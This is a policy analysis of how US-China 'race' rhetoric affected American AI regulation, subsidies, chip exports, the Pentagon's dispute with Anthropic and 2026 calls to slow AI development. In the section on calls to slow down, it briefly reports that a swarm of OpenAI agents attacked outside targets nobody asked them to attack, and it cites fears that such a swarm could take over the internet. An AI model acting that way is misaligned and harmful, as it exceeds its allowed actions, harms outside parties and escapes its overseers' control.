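Trump also faced pressure for stricter rules. Days before the planned ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory, Frazier and Rozenshtein report. Despite the talk of China, Trump did not drop the order altogether, but he did not make testing mandatory.

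#### The draft for a self-regulatory body

The administration later circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Such an organisation writes and enforces rules for its own members, usually under government supervision, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does for American stockbrokers.

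The fate of this draft is weak evidence about race talk. A proposed regulator can also stall because agencies compete to supervise it, companies distrust their rivals' influence over the rules, or a president loses interest. Sacks's complaint that leading laboratories use safety to secure favourable regulation is unrelated to China, and it would also apply to a regulator those laboratories might dominate.

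### The state laws that passed

California and New York adopted safety laws for frontier models while the industry and the White House warned that state laws would help China. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws.

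Well-funded opponents of AI regulation cited competition with China. The head of the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, warned that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead." In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. Transformer reports that the fund promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

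SB 53 and the RAISE Act are weaker than their sponsors first wanted. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors, while SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53 before she signed it. Companies had objected to the cost and legal risk of the stricter versions, as well as to the supposed benefit to China. Newsom had also asked a group of experts for advice after he vetoed SB 1047. The opposition probably weakened the laws, but the China argument was only part of that opposition.

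Newsom's change of position also suggests that the 2024 veto had more to do with the bill's content than with race talk. Race talk was at least as loud in 2025 as it had been a year earlier, but he signed the second bill, whose content had changed more than the rivalry had.

The White House did not apply its argument consistently either. In May 2026 Semafor reported that OpenAI was seeking AI regulation in the states and that the White House had allowed this despite the December order. Officials who believed that any state regulation would let China take the lead would have had no reason to make an exception for OpenAI.

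### The federal bills

Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier AI. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complaining that no federal agency has clear authority to act when something goes wrong with the most powerful systems.

Several warnings from AI companies made AI regulation an urgent subject in September 2026. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson, who had already rejected a moratorium, said Congress should not rush into rules it did not understand.

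Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, describes wide disagreement in Congress about what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a narrower plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development." If Rogers meant it, he changed his mind because of Amodei, who talks about the race and also wants more regulation.

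By early December Congress had three major proposals before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

- Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations of frontier models but no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
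- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

These proposals are stricter than anything Congress seriously considered in 2025, so race talk has not kept strong rules off the agenda. It could still stop them from becoming law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) observes that bills from the new Congress will have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so the China argument may need to persuade only Trump to block a bill.

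Trump's decisions on different bills could show how much the race argument matters to him. Requiring approval before release could delay American models, while requiring accident reports would delay them very little. If he is mainly worried about the lead over China, he should be more willing to sign a reporting law than an approval law. If he rejects both, general opposition to regulation would better explain his decisions.

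### Cause, justification or no effect

The table judges whether race talk helped cause each decision or only justified what officials or lobbyists already wanted.

| Episode | Result | Judgement on race talk |
|---|---|---|
| Federal privacy bill, 2022 | No floor vote | No effect |
| Federal antitrust bill, 2022 | No floor vote | Justification; possibly a minor cause |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Vetoed by Newsom | Probably no effect |
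| Repeal of Order 14110, January 2025 | Repealed by Trump | Justification |
| Ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 | No effect on the result |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | Signed in weaker forms | No effect on passage; unclear effect on content |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Signed by Trump | Justification |
| Testing order, May and June 2026 | Postponed, then signed with a shorter access period | Probably a partial cause |
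| Draft for a self-regulatory body, 2026 | Stalled | Unclear |
| Federal frontier AI bills, December 2026 | Pending | Too early to judge |

Private records could settle some of the doubtful cases. Schumer's counts of likely votes and the reasons undecided senators gave him would be the most useful records on the antitrust bill. The advice Newsom received from his staff and state agencies before the veto would be the most useful on SB 1047. Successive drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with the companies' comments on each draft, would show which objections led to which cuts.

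The testing order probably left the best records for judging whether race talk mattered. The White House should have a log of Trump's calls on 20 and 21 May 2026, which would show whether Musk and Zuckerberg reached him before he cancelled. Marked-up drafts and staff emails from the following 12 days could show why officials chose 30 days. The case for race talk as a cause would be much stronger if they worked from estimates of how quickly Chinese developers were catching up, but commercial interest would explain the change better if they asked companies how long a wait they could fit into their release schedules. The public can generally start requesting such papers under the Presidential Records Act five years after a president leaves office, which in Trump's case means January 2034.

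## Whether race talk has brought public support for the AI industry

Congress removed a ban on state AI laws from its budget bill in July 2025, but the final law still gave the AI industry substantial help paying for its expansion. It raised the tax credit for building chip factories from 25 to 35 percent and let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers, in the year they bought it.

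Biden and Trump both expanded federal support for AI and the chips it runs on, and both cited competition with other countries. But most of the direct spending has gone to chipmakers and scientists. The companies that build the leading models have probably gained more from tax breaks, permits and government demand than from such spending.

### What the government has provided

The largest sum predates the AI boom. It comes from the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, passed three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The act authorised nearly $53 billion for chip-related activities, according to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025). The Pentagon's AI requests are small by comparison, though single companies can win large deals. Palantir, for example, won military contracts worth up to $10 billion, according to Transformer.

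In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research under the Department of Energy. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it by July 2026. In October the department announced another $159 million in project awards and $96 million for early-career researchers, according to Graham (2026) in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's total at 297 projects.

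The government has also started asking for shares in return for its money. It took about 10 percent of Intel in August 2025. Nazzaro (2026) reported in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* that the Commerce Department offered seven smaller chip companies a combined $874 million on similar terms in July 2026.

| Support | Sum | Recipients | Official reason |
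|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | Nearly $53 billion | Chipmakers and chip researchers | More chip production in the United States |
| Pentagon AI request, 2024 | $1.8 billion | The armed forces and their contractors | Military superiority |
| Federal land and faster permits, July 2025 | None stated | Builders of large data centres and their suppliers | National security, prosperity and scientific leadership |
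| AI export programme, July 2025 | None stated | Groups of American technology companies | Keeping allies from turning to rivals |
| Intel stake, August 2025 | $8.9 billion | Intel | Domestic chipmaking and dominance in AI |
| Genesis Mission, from November 2025 | Over $5 billion | Scientists and national laboratories | Winning the technology race; advances in energy, science and security |
| Seven chip deals, July 2026 | $874 million | GlobalFoundries, Kepler, Multibeam and four others | Jobs, and keeping the lead in chips |

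These sums overlap, because the government paid for the seven chip deals and most of the Intel stake with CHIPS Act money.

The official reasons also vary more than the phrase "winning the race" suggests. The export programme depends most directly on rivalry, since it is meant to sell American systems before Chinese companies sell theirs. The CHIPS Act owed a lot to shortages during the Covid-19 pandemic, but Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that rivalry with China made the spending politically possible. After much of Biden's social programme failed in Congress, he could still win votes for public investment by presenting it as a matter of national security. On that account, Biden already wanted to spend, and fear of China helped determine which spending passed.

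### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) is the clearest case of officials using the race to justify both fewer rules and more support. It begins: "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." Its introduction, signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, compares this race to the space race. The comparison is odd because the government paid for the Moon landings, while the plan sets no budget and leaves most of the building to private companies.

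Several of the plan's proposals use public support to reduce regulation. Agencies that fund AI would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where state rules might make it less effective. The plan adds that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but does not specify which laws those are. The Commerce Department would remove "extraneous policy requirements" for the chip factories it subsidises. Builders of data centres would get federal land and exemptions from some environmental reviews.

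The plan also proposes to create demand. Federal agencies would have to give frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit from them, as far as practicable. Groups of companies would propose packages of chips, models and applications for export, and public lenders such as the Export-Import Bank would help arrange the sales.

The plan uses China most directly to argue for construction. It contrasts an American electricity supply that has "stagnated since the 1970s" with China's rapid expansion. It also warns that adversaries have "raced ahead" in collecting scientific data, and proposes that the government build better datasets. Its discussion of AI regulation mentions keeping "global leadership" but does not compare American rules with Chinese ones. It quotes Vice President Vance, who said that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyse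 a promising technology, an argument that does not depend on competition with China.

Some of the plan's proposals would add obligations. Companies that sell language models to the government would have to show that their systems are free of "ideological bias". Research institutions that receive federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The plan also calls for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

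Race talk may matter most here by holding a coalition together. Conservatives who dislike regulation often dislike subsidies too, and would normally object to a government that picks industries to favour. If the country is in a race, removing rules and leasing out public land can both be defended as ways to go faster. The plan is good evidence that officials found this argument useful, but weaker evidence that they would have dropped any single proposal without it, because most of the proposals have other supporters.

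### What companies had to give in return

Six days before leaving office, Biden signed Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It warned that competitors "are racing to take the lead" in AI and offered companies federal land for frontier data centres, but with a long list of conditions. On 23 July 2025, the day he released the Action Plan, Trump replaced it with Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

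| Subject | Biden's terms for federal land | Trump's order and Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | New clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour | No clean-power rule; gas and coal equipment qualifies for support |
| Costs | Companies pay for reviews, power lines and the market value of the land | No equivalent rule; loans, grants and tax incentives possible |
| Labour | Officials consider wages, apprenticeships and union agreements when choosing companies | No wage standards; public training programmes |
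| Security | Standards for protecting buildings and model weights; checks on investors | No technology from foreign adversaries; new standards for military data centres |
| Model testing | Agreement to let the AI Safety Institute evaluate models | Testing in partnership with developers, with no link to land |
| Smaller companies | A plan to offer spare computing power to start-ups | No condition on land; separate plans to widen access to computing |

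The AI Now Institute is therefore right that Trump kept the support and dropped many of the conditions. He dropped the clean energy and labour standards but kept security requirements in a different form. The conditions probably had little practical effect, because Biden's order set 30 June 2025 as the deadline for choosing companies and Trump revoked the order about three weeks after that date.

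The wording of the two orders fits poorly with the claim that race talk strips conditions from public support. Biden's order referred openly to racing competitors and imposed heavy requirements on companies. Trump's order imposed much lighter ones and mentioned neither China nor a race, although the Action Plan released the same day mentioned both. Trump's order instead promised "bold, large-scale industrial plans", an unusually frank description of industrial policy from a Republican president.

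One clause of Trump's order links public money to deregulation. American law requires an environmental review of major federal actions, and a large grant can count as one. Under the order, officials presume that the government lacks substantial control over a project if it pays less than half the cost, so the money alone does not trigger a review. A company building a $2 billion data centre could in principle accept $900 million from the government without that money triggering a review.

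On his first day, Trump revoked Biden's order requiring AI safety reporting, but he left Biden's order on federal land for AI infrastructure in force for six months, according to the dates in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. In April 2025, the Energy Department asked companies how they would develop AI infrastructure on its land, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The administration evidently wanted to remove the safety rule quickly but was willing to keep the offer of land until it had written its own version.

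#### The Intel stake

The government's deal with Intel dropped some of the conditions on its subsidies and gave the government shares in the company. Biden's CHIPS programme had asked companies that received large grants to plan for their workers' childcare and to share unexpectedly high profits with the government. Under the August 2025 agreement, reproduced in I-Connect007's *Intel, Trump Administration Reach Historic Agreement* (2025), the Commerce Department gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion that Intel had already received and its right to share in the profits from that money. In return for another $8.9 billion, the government got 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company. It has no seat on the board and must usually vote as the board recommends.

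Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the deal to "dominance in artificial intelligence". But Intel had already won the $8.9 billion in grants, so the deal gave it no extra money, only earlier payment on different terms. Court documents described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) suggest the company had little choice. According to Intel's notes, a Commerce Department lawyer warned its finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The proposed terms were "not, in their current form, attractive", according to the board's minutes. Intel's lawyers now say the board did negotiate and won improvements, including immediate payment.

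Earlier that month, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Suspicion of China can therefore give the government power over a company as well as a reason to help it. Taxpayers have done well so far, as the stake was worth $42 billion by July 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*).

#### Whether support replaced rules

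The order of events only partly fits the AI Now Institute's account of a move beyond deregulation to direct support. Congress passed the CHIPS Act more than a year before Biden required any company to report safety tests, so support came before the first significant federal rules on AI. Support and regulation then both grew until January 2025, when Trump removed the rules and kept the support. By June 2026 he was adding a voluntary testing scheme while the subsidies continued.

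Support has therefore grown whether rules were tightening or loosening, but what the government asked for in return changed in 2025. Biden asked companies for clean power, good wages and model testing, which benefit people outside the company. Trump has more often asked for shares, which benefit the Treasury and give officials influence over the company. Political Wire's *Trump Takes Equity Stakes in Dozens of Firms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that AI executives wonder whether the government will seek stakes in their companies next.

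### Cash, permission and demand

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. Their plans for 2026 came to as much as $740 billion, according to company figures that Fortune published in October of that year. The whole CHIPS Act would have paid for about seven weeks of their 2025 spending, and the Genesis Mission's $5 billion for less than five days. In any case, neither programme exists mainly to pay these four companies. (Their totals include some spending abroad and some that has nothing to do with AI, but correcting for that would not change the picture.)

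Some of the support also goes from companies to the government. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into the Genesis Mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). That is nearly half of what federal agencies had committed by July. Credits may cost a company much less than their stated value, and they get scientists used to its products, so this is partly marketing. Still, the contributions suggest that the companies don't mainly want the government's cash.

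Companies with this much capital have more trouble finding electricity and sites than finding money. If a company gets a permit a year earlier, it can start earning a year earlier from a data centre that cost billions. But federal permission has a limited effect because states and local governments control most decisions about zoning and electricity supply. Private investors also value government purchases because the government is a large customer that rarely goes bankrupt.

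Tax breaks are probably worth more than the grants. At the 21 percent federal tax rate, a company that deducts $100 billion of equipment at once can postpone up to $21 billion in tax. Most of this tax is delayed rather than forgiven, since the company would otherwise have deducted the cost over several years, but delaying a payment that large is valuable. The deduction is available to every industry, including those with no Chinese competitor, so an AI race isn't needed to explain what may be the most valuable help the largest AI companies receive.

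### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The United States has reacted to a foreign AI programme before. In October 1981 Japan's trade ministry presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. The ten-year project started in 1982. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that it could make Japan the leader of the computer industry.

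American companies and officials responded quickly. In 1982 a group of computer and chip companies formed a joint research venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. The following year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion on advanced computing and AI over ten years. DARPA planned a self-driving vehicle for the army, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles.

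In 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which eased antitrust law for companies that did research together. Courts had to weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. Companies that notified the government of their venture in advance would owe only actual damages rather than triple damages if they lost a lawsuit. Antitrust law still applied, so this was a narrow kind of deregulation.

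Sematech followed in 1987, when fourteen American chip companies founded it to improve manufacturing. The Pentagon contributed roughly $100 million a year, and the members matched it. Japanese companies had by then overtaken American ones in world chip sales, so the members were responding to a loss that had already happened.

The Fifth Generation project spent a little under ¥57 billion, perhaps a third of what DARPA's programme cost. It built working parallel computers but fell far short of its goals for reasoning and language, and ordinary computers soon outperformed its specialised machines. The fear of Japanese AI had been badly exaggerated. DARPA's programme also failed to produce the machine intelligence it had promised, although it paid for useful work on parallel computing.

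Sematech's record is harder to judge. American companies regained the lead in chip sales in the early 1990s, and Sematech's board decided in 1994 to stop taking federal money after 1996. But the United States had also signed a trade agreement on chips with Japan in 1986, South Korean companies were taking business from Japanese ones, and Intel was selling large numbers of microprocessors. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that Sematech's members had cut their own research spending by about $300 million, apparently because sharing research saved them from duplicating it. If so, Sematech made research more efficient, but its members might have funded it without a subsidy.

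The 1980s closely resemble today in that fear of a foreign rival came before both public money and looser rules, under a Republican president who already favored looser rules. Some of the fears were exaggerated and others justified, since Japan's AI project disappointed while its chipmakers were beating American companies. The order of events does not show that fear caused the policies, because DARPA had funded AI since the 1960s, Ronald Reagan was already raising military spending, and his officials had begun to relax antitrust enforcement before 1984.

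The differences also limit how much the comparison can tell us about the present. A billion dollars from DARPA could shape AI research in the 1980s, when few private investors were interested in it, but it would be a tiny fraction of AI companies' capital budgets in 2026. Japan was also an ally that depended on American protection, so officials could settle much of the dispute through trade talks.

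### Separating the race from other motives

Politicians who support a chip factory may want to beat China, create jobs at home or avoid another shortage. They can sincerely hold all three aims, but each favours different spending. Someone mainly concerned with jobs would spread the money over many districts and prefer factories to data centres, which employ few people once they are running. Someone worried about shortages would pay for ordinary chips and minerals as well as advanced chips, and might be satisfied with a factory in a friendly country. A government determined to win an AI race would concentrate on the most advanced computing, even if that created few jobs.

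The record so far is mixed. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) stresses that applications came from all 50 states, which tends to appeal to members of Congress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* lists $26.7 billion of federal investments in thirty deals since January 2025, including some in minerals, energy and logistics. Some of these have much more to do with China than with AI, such as the $400 million the government put into the mining company MP Materials to reduce China's hold on the supply of magnets. The administration buys shares in so many industries that it would probably have wanted part of Intel even without an AI race.

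The first Genesis projects and the seven chip deals both came within two weeks of the alarm over Kimi K3 in July 2026, but officials must have started choosing the recipients long before, so the timing is weak evidence that the alarm prompted the support. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2028, due in early 2027, will be a better test. If the race is driving support, the request should sharply increase spending on advanced AI but not on other research and manufacturing programmes.

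According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. If those reports are right, some of the mission's billions were already meant for other scientific research, and race talk has changed what the government pays for more than how much it spends.

The lawsuit over the Intel stake may produce the most direct evidence. Shareholders argue that the CHIPS Act allows grants and loans but not the purchase of shares, according to The Daily Wire's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies*. A federal court in Delaware is due to hold a hearing on 10 December 2026. The remarks reported so far concern the president's deadline for a deal and the value to Intel of having the administration on its side. If the case continues, the Commerce Department may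 have to hand over its messages from August 2025. These could show whether officials discussed Intel's importance to American AI before they settled on 10 percent, or added that reason only when they wrote the press release.

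## Whether race talk puts governments and AI companies on the same side

Race talk has given Washington and the AI industry a common aim but has not settled how either should pursue it. By 2026 the Trump administration had offered AI companies federal land, faster permits, tax breaks and help with exports. That year it also barred one leading AI developer from military work and rejected calls from the heads of several others to slow the technology down.

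### Ties between Washington and the industry

Many of Trump's technology officials came from one circle of investors. According to Transformer, David Sacks had been chief operating officer of PayPal, which Peter Thiel co-founded, and had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan had been a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. Vice President JD Vance had worked for one of Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel spent $15 million supporting Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

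Officials with these backgrounds probably share many of the industry's assumptions, but Trump may have chosen them because they already agreed with him. None of them came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they represent only part of the industry. Biden's officials had other connections. Transformer, citing Wired, traces Biden's chip controls to a few people who overlapped at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the White House science office. One of them, Tarun Chhabra, later joined Anthropic.

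Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alex Karp of Palantir personally. For companies this large, $1 million is a cheap way to start on good terms with a president, whatever they think of his policies. The donations gave limited protection, since less than three months after the inauguration the government stopped Nvidia from selling its main product for the Chinese market.

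Military contracts create a more lasting common interest. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The sums were small for companies raising billions, but the work made each a regular supplier to the armed forces. Even so, Anthropic and the Pentagon soon fell out over terms.

Several developers had relaxed their own rules before taking on this work. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against its part in Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for analysing drone footage. OpenAI removed a ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025. Google's executives said there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Because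 Google gave the race as its reason, its change is connected to race talk more directly than any donation or appointment is, though the prospect of contracts would also explain it.

### Chip exports

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia designed slower chips that met the limits. Officials tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply. In its last week in office, the administration extended the limits to most of the world with the "AI diffusion rule," the three-tier system that OpenAI later asked the government to loosen. Only about 18 close allies could buy freely. Trump withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

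| Date | Decision | How it was supposed to help win the race |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden restricts chip sales to China | Chinese developers have less computing power |
| January 2025 | Biden issues the diffusion rule | Advanced AI stays in American and allied hands |
| April 2025 | Trump blocks the H20 | China loses a chip well suited to running AI models |
| May 2025 | Trump withdraws the diffusion rule | Other countries keep buying American technology |
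| July 2025 | Trump allows the H20 again | Chinese developers stay dependent on American chips |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200 for a 25 percent fee | The same, with revenue for the government |

Nvidia and Anthropic argued for opposite policies on chip exports, and both said they wanted America to win. Nvidia called the diffusion rule "misguided." Phenomenal World reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump to lift the ban on selling H20 chips to China, arguing that it was better for China to depend on American-designed chips than to go without them. Anthropic supported the diffusion rule in April 2025 and asked for a stricter version. It warned that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed others with live lobsters, and Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales." In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared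 selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Nvidia sees the race as one for market share, while Anthropic sees it as one to build the first powerful AI. Krishnan, then a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and an official who believes that has much less reason to keep chips from China.

In March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, no major technology company suggested letting China have leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World. By that summer, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was arguing in public that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The administration talked about winning the race throughout, even as it moved within months from a position close to Anthropic's to one close to Nvidia's.

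Trump may also have had reasons other than lobbying. He wanted a trade deal with China, which controls most of the world's supply of the rare earths that American manufacturers need. DeepSeek's success had also weakened the case for controls. Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek had either managed without the restricted chips or obtained them illegally, and that the controls had failed in either case. But the controls may still have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them.

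The argument over chips also divided Trump's own side. Security experts, including officials from his first administration, wrote to Lutnick that selling the H20 was "a strategic misstep." Nvidia gained less than it had hoped because Lutnick's remark angered Beijing. Chinese officials told developers not to buy the H20, and China's internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia's chips. If China refused to buy, it would not develop the dependence that was supposed to justify the sales.

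In January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote Trump's permission for the H200 into its rules, with officials reviewing each licence application. Parekh notes that the companies were still on opposite sides that December, when Huang was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In September 2025, Semafor reported that Anthropic had annoyed the White House by refusing to let federal law enforcement agencies use its chatbot, Claude, for some kinds of surveillance. Anthropic might otherwise have seemed a natural ally for an administration determined to beat China, since it wanted tighter chip controls, sold its models to the armed forces, and stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies that same month.

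The Pentagon's complaint was similar. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In a January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

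Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February, though he said that democracies should use AI to defeat their autocratic adversaries. On the night of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. His account suggests that the Pentagon objected less to such limits than to a supplier that insisted on enforcing its own.

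On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude "a significant supply chain risk." Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The armed forces were already using Claude in the war with Iran, which had begun on 28 February, the day after the deadline.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that in August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Judges Katsas and Rao accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and Judge Henderson dissented.

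On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands until the court acts.

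Race talk helps explain why the Pentagon wanted AI without conditions, since Hegseth believed moving too slowly was the greater danger. It does not explain why he went beyond cancelling a contract. The law the appeals court considered dates from 2018, when Congress worried about foreign suppliers such as the Russian security company Kaspersky. Hegseth used it against an American company that agreed with him about the foreign threat. If the California court was right about retaliation, his anger at Anthropic's public criticism mattered more than any calculation about China.

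### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter asking the government to develop ways to pace AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports 1,134 signatories in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become convinced because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

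Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government for a waiver. He argued that limiting the pace would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI."

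Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic. Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also signalled support, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Stanciuc observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the frontier models the United States is using to race China.

Trump refused the next day, saying he wanted to keep the country's lead over China. On 14 September, in a phone call with Huang during a conference in Los Angeles, he called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. He also asked on social media when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy."

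Doubting the danger and competing with China are separate reasons not to slow down. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no cause to slow down, with or without a Chinese rival. The China argument would matter more to a president who believed the warnings, because it is a reason to keep going even if the risks are real. Trump's refusal is therefore good evidence that he finds the argument useful, but it does little to show that he would have agreed to a slowdown without it.

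#### The White House accord

Trump did give the companies part of what they had asked for. On 29 September, four days after Anthropic lost its appeal, Amodei went to the White House with the leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI. Under the accord, each developer of frontier models should have four layers of protection, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

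- controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside evaluators resemble Amodei's first step, but the accord is voluntary and does not limit the pace of development. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks treated the accord as a solution, while Amodei called it only "a start." The signatories left open the possibility of later laws.

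Trump's position on working with China was also mixed, as he was apparently willing to exchange warnings but not to slow down alongside it. During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported.

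#### Amodei's plan for legislation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a pace for the frontier as a whole. According to Parekh, companies would have to assess models they use only internally as well as those they sell, and a government agency could block a training run, not just a release. To control the pace, Amodei prefers to stop models that reach dangerous abilities without adequate safeguards, rather than cap the computing power companies may use.

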